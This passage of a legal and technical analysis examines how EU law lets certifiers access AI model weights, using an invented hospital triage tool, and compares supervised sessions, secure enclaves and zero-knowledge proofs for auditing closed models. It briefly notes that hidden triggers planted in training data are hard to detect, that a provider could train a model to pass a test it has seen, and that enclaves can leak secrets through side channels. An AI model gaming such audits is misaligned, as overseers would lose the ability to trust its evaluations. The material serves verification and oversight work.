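The NIS2 Directive, the EU's law on the cybersecurity of important organisations, applies to the operator. Every critical entity counts as "essential" under NIS2, so the operators covered by the Commission's draft all face its strictest supervision. They must manage the risks from their suppliers, considering each direct supplier's vulnerabilities and how securely it develops its products. They must give a first warning of a significant incident within 24 hours. National authorities can inspect them, order security audits and demand evidence.

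None of this gives anyone a right to the supplier's weights. An authority can ask the operator how it checked the model, but an operator that never obtained access to the weights can offer nothing beyond that explanation. But NIS2 gives the operator a reason to negotiate for access before it buys.

From 11 December 2027, nine days after the AI Act's duties for infrastructure begin, the Cyber Resilience Act requires makers of digital products to design them securely, list their software components and fix vulnerabilities throughout a support period. Since September 2026, makers have also had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities.

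Compliance with the Cyber Resilience Act can also satisfy the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act. To qualify, both the product and the maker's procedures must comply, and the declaration of conformity must demonstrate the level of protection that Article 15 requires. Compliance with the Cyber Resilience Act does not establish accuracy or robustness against ordinary faults, so a grid model could be secure against intruders and still choose the wrong lines.

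The Cyber Resilience Act can also require an outside assessor. It lists "important" and "critical" products, including firewalls and smart meter gateways, and sets stricter procedures for many of them. If such a product is also a high-risk AI system under internal control, those procedures apply to its cybersecurity and internal control still covers everything else, according to a recital reproduced by Springlex (2024). Software that disconnects power lines is not listed as such, so its maker would normally assess its cybersecurity too.

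### How aviation examines the learning process

Aircraft makers can't certify their own safety software in this way. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) reviews the evidence, more closely when the risk is higher. Aviation law is listed in Section B of the AI Act's Annex I, as machinery law now is, so the Act's assessment procedure doesn't apply.

In November 2025, EASA published its first proposed rules on trustworthy AI (Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07) and invited comments until February 2026. The rules cover data-trained systems that assist people or work with them, but not more autonomous AI. A second proposal would adapt the framework to particular fields, such as aircraft design and air traffic management.

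The central idea is "learning assurance", which EASA had set out in a concept paper in 2024. Developers of conventional aviation software trace each piece of code back to a requirement. Nobody can do that for an individual weight, so EASA asks for evidence about the process that produced the weights. The applicant has to:

- define the conditions in which the model must work;
- show that the data are complete and representative for those conditions, and keep the test data separate;
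- record the model's architecture, the training method and settings, and how training progressed;
- measure performance on the test data and justify the expectation that it will hold for new data;
- check that small changes in the training data or the inputs don't cause large changes in the results;
- verify the model again after converting it for the aircraft's hardware.

The last item would also matter for the grid model. Engineers may round a network's weights to fit it onto a small relay, which can change decisions close to the threshold, and tests on the original model would not detect those changes.

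In 2023, EASA also published a report with the manufacturer Collins Aerospace on using proofs of the kind described above for a neural network that estimates how long a mechanical bearing will last. The applicant can run such analyses on its own machines and show EASA the method and results, so the agency doesn't need to keep the weights.

This approach requires much more than Annex VI and would be expensive for a small supplier of grid software. There is also little experience so far to show whether it catches faults that ordinary testing misses. But many of the records cost little to keep from the start and are almost impossible to reconstruct later. A grid operator could require them in a purchase contract without waiting for a law that gives outsiders the right to request them.

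## One hospital triage tool deployed in three ways

A buyer can obtain by contract only what the seller has, and many companies that sell AI products don't have the weights of the models their products use. The following invented example shows the consequences.

A small company makes a triage tool for emergency departments. A nurse enters a patient's complaint, age and vital signs, and the tool proposes one of five levels of urgency. If it mistook a heart attack for indigestion, the patient could collapse in the waiting room, so the tool belongs in medical device class IIb and a notified body must assess it. Annex III of the AI Act also lists emergency triage as a high-risk use. Under the 2026 amendment, such a tool follows the procedure in device law, but the amendment leaves unclear which start date applies to a product that is both a medical device and listed in Annex III. The company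 would be wise to prepare for the earlier date, 2 December 2027.

The company could build the tool in three ways:

- **Version A** sends each case over the internet to a closed language model that a large supplier runs on its own servers.
- **Version B** uses an open-weight general-purpose model, meaning one whose weights anyone can download. The company has trained it further on 20,000 past triage cases and runs it on its own servers.
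- **Version C** uses a small model that the company trained from scratch on hospital records and installs on a computer in each hospital.

Versions A and B also read the patient's referral letter. Version C reads only numbers and coded complaints.

| | Version A | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Supplier | Maker | Maker, with a copy in each hospital |
| Training data | Supplier | Original developer; the maker has only the triage cases | Maker |
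| Logs | Maker and hospital, perhaps also supplier | Maker and hospital | Hospital |
| Who can show the model to a notified body | Supplier | Maker | Maker |
| Who decides when the model changes | Supplier | Maker | Maker, together with the hospital |

Logs are automatic records of what the system did. According to Osborne Clarke's copy of the amended Act, the maker and the hospital must each keep any logs they control for at least six months. In version C, the maker may control no logs. If the hospital doesn't share its logs, the maker can't see how often nurses overrule the tool, even though the Act requires the maker to monitor the product after the sale. In version A, the supplier may also record the questions and answers, but these rules don't require it to, because it isn't the provider of the triage tool.

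### A request for the model in each version

Suppose the notified body wants to know whether wording in a referral letter can make the tool downgrade an urgent patient. It has tried a few dozen known tricks without success and now wants to use the weights to search for new ones. Assume it has met the conditions in point 4.5 of Annex VII, which also applies to medical devices.

In version A, the maker can only forward the request to its supplier. If the supplier refuses, the maker is the one that goes without a certificate. (The makers of Prof. Valmed would face the same problem.)

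In version B, the maker can let the notified body run its search on the maker's own servers. But if "training models" means versions saved during training, the maker can't fully meet point 4.5, because developers of open-weight models usually publish only the finished version. The maker then has intermediate versions only from its own additional training.

In version C, the maker can show the finished model and any earlier versions it has kept. The question about referral letters doesn't arise, but the notified body might ask whether a lower oxygen level can ever make the tool propose a lower urgency. For a small model with a few dozen inputs, a program may be able to prove from the weights that this never happens, as with the grid model in the previous section.

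### What a supplier owes the maker

Article 25(4) requires a written agreement between the maker and its model supplier that covers technical access and any other help the maker needs to comply with the Act. The 2026 amendment added "AI model" to the list of things supplied, so a company that sells access to a language model can no longer argue that the paragraph covers only systems and tools.

The amendment also introduced fines. During the negotiations, MLex's *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* described a provisional deal to extend the duties to general-purpose model providers and make breaches punishable. In the Future of Life Institute's copy of the final text, the fine for breaching Article 25(2) or 25(4) is up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. For a supplier with a turnover of €10 billion, the limit is €300 million. The duty to have an agreement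 binds both sides, so the maker could be fined too, but as a small company with a turnover of €4 million, its limit would be €120,000.

These duties could still shrink for medical devices, because the Commission's power to exempt regulated products from individual requirements extends to Article 25.

### Whether "technical access" includes the weights

The maker's best argument is that the agreement must enable the maker to "fully comply" with the Act. Compliance may include giving a notified body access to the model under point 4.5, and in version A only the supplier can make that possible. The Medical Devices Regulation gives this argument some support because it allows unannounced audits of a manufacturer's suppliers where appropriate.

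The maker can also cite the Commission's reading of a similar phrase in Article 92, "technical means and tools", which describes its own access to general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the details, includes access to the model's weights. (It lists source code separately, which supports the narrow reading of "source code" in the rules for national authorities.)

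The supplier can reply that point 4.5 mentions trained models and parameters, so lawmakers knew how to refer to the weights and chose a vaguer term in Article 25. Article 25(2) calls for "targeted technical access, including for testing and validation", which a supplier can provide over an ordinary connection. The agreement must also follow the "generally acknowledged state of the art", and suppliers of closed models don't usually show customers their weights. The recitals to the amendment don't explain the term.

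Trade secrets help the supplier less than it might expect. Article 25(5) expressly preserves their protection under paragraphs 2 and 3 but doesn't mention paragraph 4, which governs the agreement with a model supplier. The omission may be an oversight, and trade-secret law applies anyway. But as in point 4.5, that law probably affects how access takes place more than whether it does.

I think the supplier doesn't have to show the maker its weights. But once a notified body has met the conditions in point 4.5, an agreement that makes inspection impossible doesn't serve its purpose. The supplier could let the notified body's staff carry out a supervised inspection on its own premises, without the maker seeing anything. No court has decided this, so a maker should negotiate a clause allowing inspection before it builds a product on a closed model. Article 25 allows the AI Office to recommend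 voluntary contract terms, and a standard inspection clause would especially help small companies that can't negotiate with a large supplier.

### What a model's developer must disclose

Some information is due without negotiation. Article 53 requires the provider of a general-purpose model to document it for companies that want to build on it. Annex XII sets the minimum contents, including:

- the tasks the model is meant for and the provider's policy on acceptable use;
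- the architecture and the number of parameters;
- the formats and maximum size of inputs and outputs;
- what a company needs in order to integrate the model into its own system;
- the type and origin of the training data, and how the provider selected and cleaned them.

The supplier in version A must therefore say how many weights its model has, but doesn't have to reveal the weights themselves. Its acceptable use policy is worth checking early because it may forbid medical triage.

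Authorities can request a fuller file under Annex XI, which covers the main design choices, the computing power used in training, the number of data points and the methods for detecting bias. Annex XII doesn't list bias-detection methods, although the maker has to address bias in its own file. But Article 53 also requires the information to give the maker a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations and to help it comply with the Act, so the maker can cite that requirement to ask for more than the minimum.

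Providers can show that they meet these duties by signing a voluntary code, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which contains three measures on this documentation. A company that becomes a provider by fine-tuning a general-purpose model has to document only its own modification, according to the text reproduced in the European Commission's *Codice di condotta per l'uso dell'IA per finalità generali* (2025). This could matter in version B if the additional training were extensive, though 20,000 triage cases are very few compared with the data used to train a general-purpose model.

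A maker that doesn't get the information it needs can complain to the AI Office. If a market surveillance authority can't finish investigating the triage tool because it lacks information about the underlying model, Article 75(3) lets it ask the AI Office to enforce access. The AI Office then has 30 days to pass on whatever it considers relevant. Article 75(3) doesn't mention notified bodies, so it can't help the maker of version A get its certificate.

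### What open weights leave unknown

In version B, nobody has to negotiate for the weights. But the notified body may also ask for the training data, and the maker has only its 20,000 triage cases and can't tell from the weights what else the model was trained on.

Problems in the training data can undermine ordinary testing. Suppose the notified body tests the tool on a published collection of emergency cases and finds 95% of its ratings correct. If the original training data included those cases and their answers, the tool may have partly memorised them and may do worse on new patients. The notified body can avoid this problem by using unpublished cases. Ruling out a hidden trigger that someone planted in the training data is much harder, and having the weights doesn't make it easy.

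Under the Act, the maker of version B is entitled to less documentation than the maker of version A. Article 53 exempts developers from documenting a model for authorities and customers if they release it under a free and open-source licence and publish the weights, the architecture and information on its use. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training takes more than 10²⁵ calculations. A tool's maker may therefore get better documents for a very large open model than for a medium-sized one.

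Article 25(4) has a different open-source exemption. It frees people who publish tools, services, processes or components under an open licence from having to make an agreement with everyone who uses them, but it excludes general-purpose models. In version B, it therefore covers the free software that runs the model but not the model itself.

Taken literally, the rule would require a developer whose model thousands of companies have downloaded to have a written agreement with each one that uses it in a high-risk system. The licence might count as that agreement, but such licences typically promise no help. The maker of the high-risk system already has the weights, so it mainly needs information about the training data, which Article 53 may not oblige the developer to provide. The Commission is preparing guidelines on how responsibilities are divided between suppliers and makers, and they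 should address this case.

The maker can avoid much of the problem by choosing a model from one of the few developers that publish more than the weights. The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, has also released the training data, code and many intermediate versions of its OLMo models. Such a model may be weaker than the best open-weight ones, but a triage tool doesn't need to write software or prove theorems.

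### When the hospital becomes the provider

A hospital that uses version C might retrain the model on its own patients' data. If the retraining is a substantial modification, the hospital becomes the provider of the changed tool under Article 25(1), and the original maker must give the hospital the documents and technical access described in the previous section.

The exception for a company that has ruled out changing its system into a high-risk one doesn't seem to help this maker, because the triage tool was already high-risk. The maker could still reasonably forbid retraining in the contract as a precaution.

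The exception does apply if a hospital sets up a general chatbot to sort emergency patients even though the company selling it clearly states that customers must not turn it into a high-risk system. The hospital then becomes the provider and can't claim the company's help. It would have to assess the system with no right to documents or access from the developer, and would probably fail.

Paragraph 4 contains no such exception for model suppliers. A supplier whose terms prohibit medical use could argue that it never supplied its model for a triage tool, and that a customer who broke the terms can't demand an agreement. That seems fair if the supplier enforces the terms, but less so if it knowingly accepts payment from medical companies.

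### How the AI Office can examine the underlying model

The AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model under Article 92 to check whether the developer complies with the Act, if the developer's documents are not enough. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms from the most capable models.

For this purpose, the implementing regulation allows the European Commission to require, by decision, access to the weights, the servers that run the model, and the model's internal state while someone is using it. This access can be as extensive as that of the company's own employees. The Commission can also order the company to switch off logging that would record the evaluators' work, which avoids a weakness of supervised inspections, where the company sees every test. These rules took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the introduction to the European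 Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

The Commission can appoint outside experts for an evaluation. It must first consider their security arrangements and their links to the developer, including contracts over at least the previous 12 months. A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its turnover, whichever is higher.

This power can't replace point 4.5, because the AI Office would examine the language model, not the triage tool. It might find that the supplier in version A documented its model properly without learning whether the tool recognises a heart attack. The maker can't order an evaluation, and the implementing regulation doesn't entitle a notified body to the results.

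Under the Code of Practice's safety and security chapter, which covers only models with systemic risk, signatories generally commit to having independent evaluators examine those models. There are exceptions, such as for a model that is no riskier than one already assessed. The company can provide access over the internet, on its own premises or hardware, or by publishing the weights, so an evaluator doesn't necessarily receive a copy. The commitments concern dangers such as help with biological weapons, so a report written under the Code would contain little about the accuracy of triage.

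### A biometric system from the developer of its own model

Suppose the supplier in version A uses its general-purpose model to build an emotion recognition system and sells that system to shopping centres. The system falls under the biometrics point of Annex III. Because the same company developed both the model and the system, Article 75(1) makes the AI Office the system's exclusive supervisor.

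If the system needs a third-party assessment, the company applies to the Commission, which assigns the work to a notified body. The company pays the notified body directly, but the body acts on behalf of the Commission, which can withdraw the task immediately if the work is inadequate. The Commission, not the company, appears to choose the notified body, so the body has less reason to fear losing customers if it asks for the weights.

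The notified body also doesn't depend on an agreement between two companies, because its applicant has the weights, the training data and the earlier versions. The conditions in point 4.5 still apply. After the sale, the AI Office can order access to the system and can separately evaluate the underlying model under Article 92.

If the same company sold a triage tool, a national authority would instead supervise the tool and the company would choose its own notified body, because Article 75(1) excludes products covered by the laws in Annex I. The company would still have the weights, so the notified body could request them directly. A hospital or shopping centre that only uses one of these systems remains under national supervision either way.

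### Models that change without notice

The maker of version A may test its tool thoroughly and find a year later that it is running on a different model. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. When asked whether a number was prime, the March version was right 84% of the time and the June version 51%. The June version was not worse at everything, but a product tested on one version could behave quite differently on the other. Customers who had chosen a version by date could keep it for a while, but those who had asked for "GPT-4" were moved to the new version automatically.

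Choosing a dated version doesn't prevent every change. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that three faults in the software running its Claude models had made some answers worse over several weeks. One of them affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour. Checking that the weights were the same would not have revealed these software faults.

Version B carries a similar risk if the maker rents a service to run its open model. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Gao, Liang and Guestrin tested 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models. Eleven gave answers that differed measurably from those of Meta's published weights. A service may, for example, round the weights to save memory. The maker can compare the service's answers with those from its own copy of the weights, which it could not do with a closed model.

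Like the makers of Prof. Valmed, the maker of version A can watch for changes by repeating a fixed set of questions, for example 500 test cases every night. Language models often vary their answers slightly, so suppose about 15 ratings differ from one night to the next when nothing has changed. Chance alone would rarely push that number above 27, so if 40 differ, something has probably changed, and the maker can investigate. The test would miss a change that affects only a rare group, such as pregnant women with chest pain, unless the cases include enough of them.

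The less often the maker runs this test, the more patients a bad change can affect before anyone notices. Suppose a hospital sees 200 emergency patients a day, and a change doubles the share of patients the tool rates as less urgent than they are, from 2% to 4%. That is four more patients a day, so with a weekly test the change could affect up to 28. If the logs record the model version and the time of each answer, the hospital can at least find out which patients to check.

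For biometric systems, point 4.7 of Annex VII requires the provider to report both changes it plans and those of which it "otherwise becomes aware", in the European Commission's text, such as a supplier replacing a model unannounced. The notified body then decides whether the system needs a new assessment or only a supplement to the certificate. Point 4.7 doesn't require the provider to look for changes, but the duty to monitor the system after sale should.

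Point 4.7 doesn't apply to the triage tool, because Article 43(3) doesn't include it among the parts of Annex VII that apply to regulated products. Device law has its own rules on significant changes, and the AI Act requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. The exemption for changes planned in advance refers to systems that continue to learn after the sale, which hardly describes a supplier's decision to replace its model. The maker of version A therefore can't count on having future models approved in advance.

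In versions B and C, the maker can test a new model before any patient depends on it and keep the old one if the new one does worse. In version A, the maker needs a contract that fixes the model version and gives enough notice before a replacement to test the new model and, if necessary, get the notified body's approval. Since even a fixed model version can start to behave differently, the maker could also have the tool stop giving advice whenever the nightly test fails. Nurses would then set priorities themselves, as they did before the hospital bought the tool.

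## Secure enclaves and cryptographic proofs as a substitute for handing over weights

The supplier behind version A of the triage tool may refuse to give a notified body its language model but still let someone test it. The two sides then need a test that protects the weights and gives a result the notified body can trust. They could hold a supervised session on the supplier's machines, run the test inside protected hardware called a secure enclave, or use a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a computation is correct without revealing the numbers in it.

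### Supervised sessions

In a supervised session, the assessor writes a program, the provider approves it, and it runs where the weights are stored. Only the agreed results leave the machine. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, describe a 2024 trial of such a procedure by the non-profit OpenMined with staff from Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute. It used an enclave, but the approval steps would work on an ordinary server too:

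1. Each side supplied a fabricated stand-in for its secret model or data, in the same format, so that a researcher could write the test without seeing the real thing.
2. The researcher submitted the program, with rules on what it could read, when it could run and who would get the results.
3. Both organisations reviewed and signed the program.
4. The program ran on the real model and data, sent the results to the researcher, and the machine then erased everything else.

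The "secret" model was GPT-2, a small public model that stood in for Anthropic's own, and the data set had five rows. With everyone on one call, the process took 28 minutes, of which transferring the files and running the test took little more than one. An assessor who needs twenty rounds, each building on the last result, would spend more than nine hours, nearly all of it on approvals, which is tolerable in an assessment that lasts months.

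The provider has to read each program carefully, because the program's output could include the weights themselves. Limiting the output of each run to 100 numbers, for example, helps because copying a face-recognition network with ten million weights would then take 100,000 runs.

The assessor takes a greater risk because the provider could fake the results on its own server or train the next version to pass a test it has seen.

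### A test inside an enclave

An enclave is a part of a computer whose memory is encrypted by the processor, so the machine's owner can't see or change what happens there. The chip also uses a built-in secret key to sign a statement of which software the enclave has loaded. Anyone can check the signature against the chip maker's public records.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a test procedure that uses secure enclaves. For example, a certifier could use it to check a face-recognition provider's claim that its system misses at most 2% of genuine matches, using 10,000 pairs of photographs the provider has never seen.

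1. The provider computes a fingerprint (hash) of its weights and puts it in the technical documentation. With a common method, the fingerprint is 64 characters long, and altering one weight changes about 60 of them.
2. The certifier computes fingerprints of its photographs and its scoring program, so neither side can later swap its files unnoticed.
3. The enclave starts and issues its signed statement, together with a new encryption key. Both sides check that it is running the software they agreed on, then encrypt their files so that only this enclave can open them.
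4. The enclave runs the test and finds 130 misses, or 1.3%. It signs a statement that links this result to the fingerprints. Allowing for chance, the true rate on such photographs is probably between 1.1% and 1.5%, so the claim holds.
5. The certifier writes the model's fingerprint into the certificate. A year later, an inspector computes the fingerprint of the model installed at an airport. If the two agree, the airport is using the weights that passed.

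If the model runs on the provider's servers, the inspector has no file to check. Schnabl and colleagues solve this by running the deployed model in an enclave as well. That enclave does not start if the fingerprint is wrong, and it attaches to each answer a signed statement naming the model and its test result.

A fingerprint of the weights alone would miss some important changes. The British police forces described earlier altered their system's behaviour by lowering its threshold, without changing the weights. The fingerprint should therefore also cover the threshold and the code that prepares the photographs.

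The fingerprint also changes when someone rounds the weights to fit a smaller machine. Schnabl and colleagues let an enclave do the rounding and sign a statement linking the old fingerprint to the new one. The statement shows where the smaller model came from, but not that it works as well as the original. In their tests, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with heavily rounded weights answered 51.4% of questions correctly on a general knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for a more precise version, though the two also differed in how much text they could handle. A certifier should therefore test the version that customers will get.

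### What enclaves cost, and who has used them

Schnabl and colleagues' prototype was slow because Amazon's enclaves ran only on ordinary processors, not on the graphics processors (GPUs) that normally run large models. Even a model with 8 billion weights produced fewer than two tokens (words or parts of words) per second. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on the same number of processor cores outside it, and $0.12 on a GPU. The enclave roughly doubled the cost, and the lack of a GPU accounts for the rest of the 48-fold difference.

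Newer GPUs can run enclaves themselves. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) cites a slowdown on Nvidia's H100 of 2.9% when the chip handles 64 requests at once and 15.4% when it handles one. Some developers also want such hardware for their own purposes. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* gives protecting model weights as one of two main reasons for working on it.

In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced the first double-blind test of a leading company's closed model. *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, by OpenMined, reports that AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, and then Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in GPU enclaves with unpublished questions. The testers could not see the weights, and Google could not see the questions or the model's responses. Isaac, Messing and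 Lum (2026) report in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that the enclaves ran on Google's own cloud. The technology should keep the cloud's operator out, but a certifier assessing a Google product might still prefer another host.

Google's pilot shows that a company will put a commercial model into an enclave for outsiders to test. But the outsiders only asked questions and scored answers, which requires only black-box access. Because the weights are also inside the enclave, an agreed program could compute with them. It could search for small changes to a photograph that cause a false match, and return only the altered photographs that worked. Being able to run this search is the strongest reason a certifier has for wanting the weights. Running it inside an enclave seems technically straightforward, though neither pilot tried it.

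Everyone still has to trust the chip maker. Researchers have extracted secrets from enclaves by observing side effects such as timing, and have found ways to interfere with their memory. Chip makers can fix such faults, but perhaps only after someone has exploited them. The parties could repeat the test on a second maker's enclaves, so that a false result would require both to fail. But this would increase the provider's risk, because a leak in either would expose the weights.

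### How a proof can hide the weights

A zero-knowledge proof doesn't need a special chip. Part of the idea can be shown with the earlier bank model, which has weights of 0.5 for each missed payment and −0.1 for each year at the same address. Suppose the bank reports a score of 1.3 for an applicant with three missed payments and two years at the same address, and 1.0 for an applicant with four missed payments and ten years.

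A checker can test the scores without recalculating each one. It picks a random number for each applicant, say 7 and 12, multiplies that applicant's figures by it, and adds the results. The combined score is 7 × 1.3 + 12 × 1.0 = 21.1. The missed payments total 7 × 3 + 12 × 4 = 69, and the years total 7 × 2 + 12 × 10 = 134. Applying the model to these totals gives 0.5 × 69 − 0.1 × 134 = 21.1, so the scores are consistent with the model. If the bank had reported 0.9 for the second applicant, the combined score would have been 19.9, which doesn't match. One such comparison can cover thousands of applicants, and because the bank doesn't know the random numbers in advance, it can't choose errors that cancel out.

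In this simple form, the checker has to know the weights. In a zero-knowledge system, the provider first publishes a commitment, which is a fingerprint of the weights combined with a long random number. (Without the random number, anyone could find the bank's weights by guessing, since there are only about four million combinations if each weight lies between −10 and 10 and has two decimals.) The provider then carries out this kind of check on disguised values. The checker learns that the equation holds for the committed weights without learning the weights themselves.

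South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) produced cryptographic proofs that a model with secret weights reached a stated accuracy or fairness score on a data set. The provider has to run the model on the data to make the proof, so it sees the certifier's test, unlike in an enclave. The certifier should release its test photographs only after the provider has committed to the weights, and can't reuse them as a secret test.

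Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, went further and proved that a model was trained on a particular data set. Their method works for simple recommendation systems and for image classifiers, and hides the weights and data but not the architecture. For an EU assessment, such a proof could be more useful than the weights. A notified body can already examine the training data, but nobody can tell from the weights whether the model was trained on the data the provider presents. *zkLLMPoT*, published in October 2026, proposes proofs of training for large language models.

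### How large a model a proof can cover

Cryptographic proofs that a particular model produced an answer have improved quickly. The main 2024 system for language models, zkLLM, took more than 13 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion weights. In November 2026, Anthropic and academic partners released FlashProve, which handles Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion weights, about 17 billion of them active for each token. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve as a way to check that a response came from the model a company claims to be using.

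The same month, *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presented a system for open-weight models that costs 6.4 cents per 4,096-token request. The system doesn't hide the weights, and about 20,000 of its proofs would reveal them completely. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) saves time by proving only a few parts of the computation. Its check of a 70-billion-weight model would have had only about a 2% chance of finding a single altered block in the middle of the network.

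| System | Model size (weights) | Proving time | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion | 803 seconds for one run | Yes |
| *Seal, Then Sample* | 70 billion | 1,259 seconds for 5 of 163 blocks | No |
| Sable | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | No |
| FlashProve | 400 billion | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens, in batches | Yes |

According to *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026), FlashProve takes about 39 minutes to commit to the weights, once per model. A proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes and takes 17 seconds to check. Proving takes 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as running the model normally.

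A certification test is small enough to make this overhead manageable. Suppose a notified body wants proof of the triage tool's rating in 1,000 cases of 1,024 tokens each. By default, FlashProve checks only one token of the reply, which is enough for a rating from 1 to 5. At its speed of about 110 tokens per second, one H100 would need about 2.6 hours. Checking the proofs would take under five hours, and they would take up 19 gigabytes of storage. The same overhead would be far too high for a hospital that wants a proof with every answer. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends full proofs for audits on demand and proofs of samples for systems that handle a constant stream of requests. Where the parties are willing to trust the hardware, it recommends enclaves instead.

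### Whether the proved model is the one in use

Large models normally calculate with rounded decimals, and the rounding can differ slightly from one machine to the next. Proofs need exact arithmetic, so these systems use a version of the model that calculates with whole numbers. Solberg's version picked the same next token as the original in 86.3% of positions, and FlashProve's did so in more than 90%. Unless the provider sells the whole-number version, the proof applies to a model that is similar but not identical to its product.

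Song's FlashProve-Next tries to avoid this by checking random samples of the model's normal calculations and tolerating small rounding differences. It is at an early stage. A full proof took 450 seconds of GPU time for a model with only 0.6 billion weights. With the default settings, a provider could get just under half of the computation wrong and still pass.

A certifier can discourage a provider from substituting another model by checking a random sample of answers. The provider signs a commitment to each calculation as it happens, and the certifier later picks, say, 50 answers at random and demands proofs. If the provider used a cheaper model for 10% of answers, the chance that the sample would include none of them is about 0.5% (0.9 to the power of 50). Song estimates that proving one answer in a hundred would roughly double the computing needed to run the service.

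Anyone who already has the weights can use a method that takes much less computation. *TOPLOC* records a fingerprint of the model's internal activity, using 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. In tests, it detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision. The checker has to repeat the calculation with its own copy of the model, so the method would suit the maker of version B, who rents servers for an open model, but not a certifier without access to a closed model's weights.

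| | Supervised session | Enclave | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the provider see the test? | Usually | No | Yes |
| What the certifier has to trust | The provider's machine | The chip maker and the enclave's software | The cryptography and the proof software |
| Main cost | Time for approvals | About 3% to 15% of speed on an H100 | 72 to 94 times the GPU time |

The proof software is new, and according to Pogorelec, Anthropic doesn't promise that FlashProve's paper, formally verified protocol and running code all match. With every method, the quality of the test also limits how useful the result is.

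### Whether these methods are "other reasonable means"

The AI Act mentions neither secure enclaves nor zero-knowledge proofs, so how they fit into Annex VII is a matter of interpretation. A provider that offers either could argue that a notified body hasn't exhausted "all other reasonable means" until it has tried the method offered.

A secure enclave or cryptographic proof would add little to a plain accuracy test, because the notified body can already run such tests itself. It would add certainty about which model gave the answers, which matters when the model runs on a supplier's servers, but it wouldn't reveal a hidden fault.

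The argument is much stronger if the enclave lets the notified body use the weights to search for attacks. This could answer the question that ordinary tests left open, and it is hard to call unreasonable when it adds a few percent to computing time. The notified body could probably even require the search as a further test under point 4.4, without first meeting the conditions in point 4.5. A provider might object that the search amounts to access to the trained model, but nobody would see the weights, and the alternative may be a direct inspection of them.

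A provider can't rely on an enclave to withhold the model from the notified body if the provider also decides which programs may run there. Investigations often raise questions that nobody foresaw, and a notified body that may submit only one program, or has its second one rejected, can reasonably conclude that the enclave is insufficient. Zero-knowledge proofs are even more limited in this way, because each one proves only a statement that both sides fixed in advance. A provider that wants to withhold its weights should therefore agree before the assessment that the notified body may write new programs after seeing the first results, and that the provider may refuse a program only if its output could reveal the model.

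## What certification costs and which providers it favours

A provider pays for most of the secure enclaves, extra tests and legal agreements before it sells anything. A company with thousands of customers can spread that cost more thinly than a start-up, which may have only a few dozen. No provider has yet had to obtain a certificate under the AI Act, so the best evidence comes from medical devices, for which the EU made third-party assessment much stricter in 2021.

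### The queue for medical device certificates

Under the Medical Devices Regulation, manufacturers eventually needed new certificates even for devices they had sold for years. Only notified bodies that a member state had designated under the new rules could issue them. There were 18 such bodies in 2020, the year before the regulation began to apply, according to Team-NB's *Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026).

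By February 2026 there were 52, according to the Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026), a survey for the European Commission. Manufacturers had filed 31,902 applications and received 18,239 certificates, two thirds of them for quality management systems and the rest for products. The applications include about 9,700 requests to change existing certificates, as well as refused and withdrawn ones, so the difference between the two totals doesn't measure the backlog. The backlog seems to be shrinking, since the number of applications per certificate issued has fallen from about four in October 2022 to fewer than two.

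The survey asked the notified bodies how long a new certificate takes after they sign a contract with the manufacturer:

| Time to a new certificate | Quality system only | Quality system and product |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 12 months | 32% of notified bodies | 8% |
| 13 to 18 months | 62% | 51% |
| 19 to 24 months | 2% | 31% |
| More than 24 months | 4% | 10% |

These are shares of notified bodies, not of products, and the bodies differ greatly in size. Of Team-NB's 41 members, two had issued more than 1,000 certificates each and 33 had issued fewer than 300.

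Manufacturers cause much of the delay. In the 2025 survey, the file was with the manufacturer for 58% of the time on average, according to IPN's *New EC survey reveals slow progress in MDR and IVDR certifications*. Only 14 of the 52 notified bodies find more than half of the files complete on arrival, and 48 report that manufacturers ask to submit their files late. Notified bodies formally refused only about 3% of applications, and rarely because they lacked staff, but these figures exclude companies they turned away before an application was made.

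Small companies do join the queue for certification. In an earlier round of the survey, the Austrian National Public Health Institute found that 90% of clients whose size was known were small or medium-sized. About a quarter of those based in the EU were microenterprises, which have fewer than ten employees. But the survey doesn't count companies that gave up or compare waiting times by company size.

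RAPS's *Team-NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates* cites a study by the consultancy EY, which found that more than half of the EU's medical device companies have reduced their product range to cope with the new rules. The figure counts companies, so one that dropped an obsolete catheter counts the same as one that withdrew a children's device with no alternative.

According to a UK Government summary, the Commission's evaluation indicates that the stricter rules also made devices safer and the market more transparent, but at a high and often disproportionate cost. The EU extended the transition periods several times because the notified bodies lacked capacity, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *Medical devices*. These delays reduced the benefits because many older devices stayed on sale under the weaker rules.

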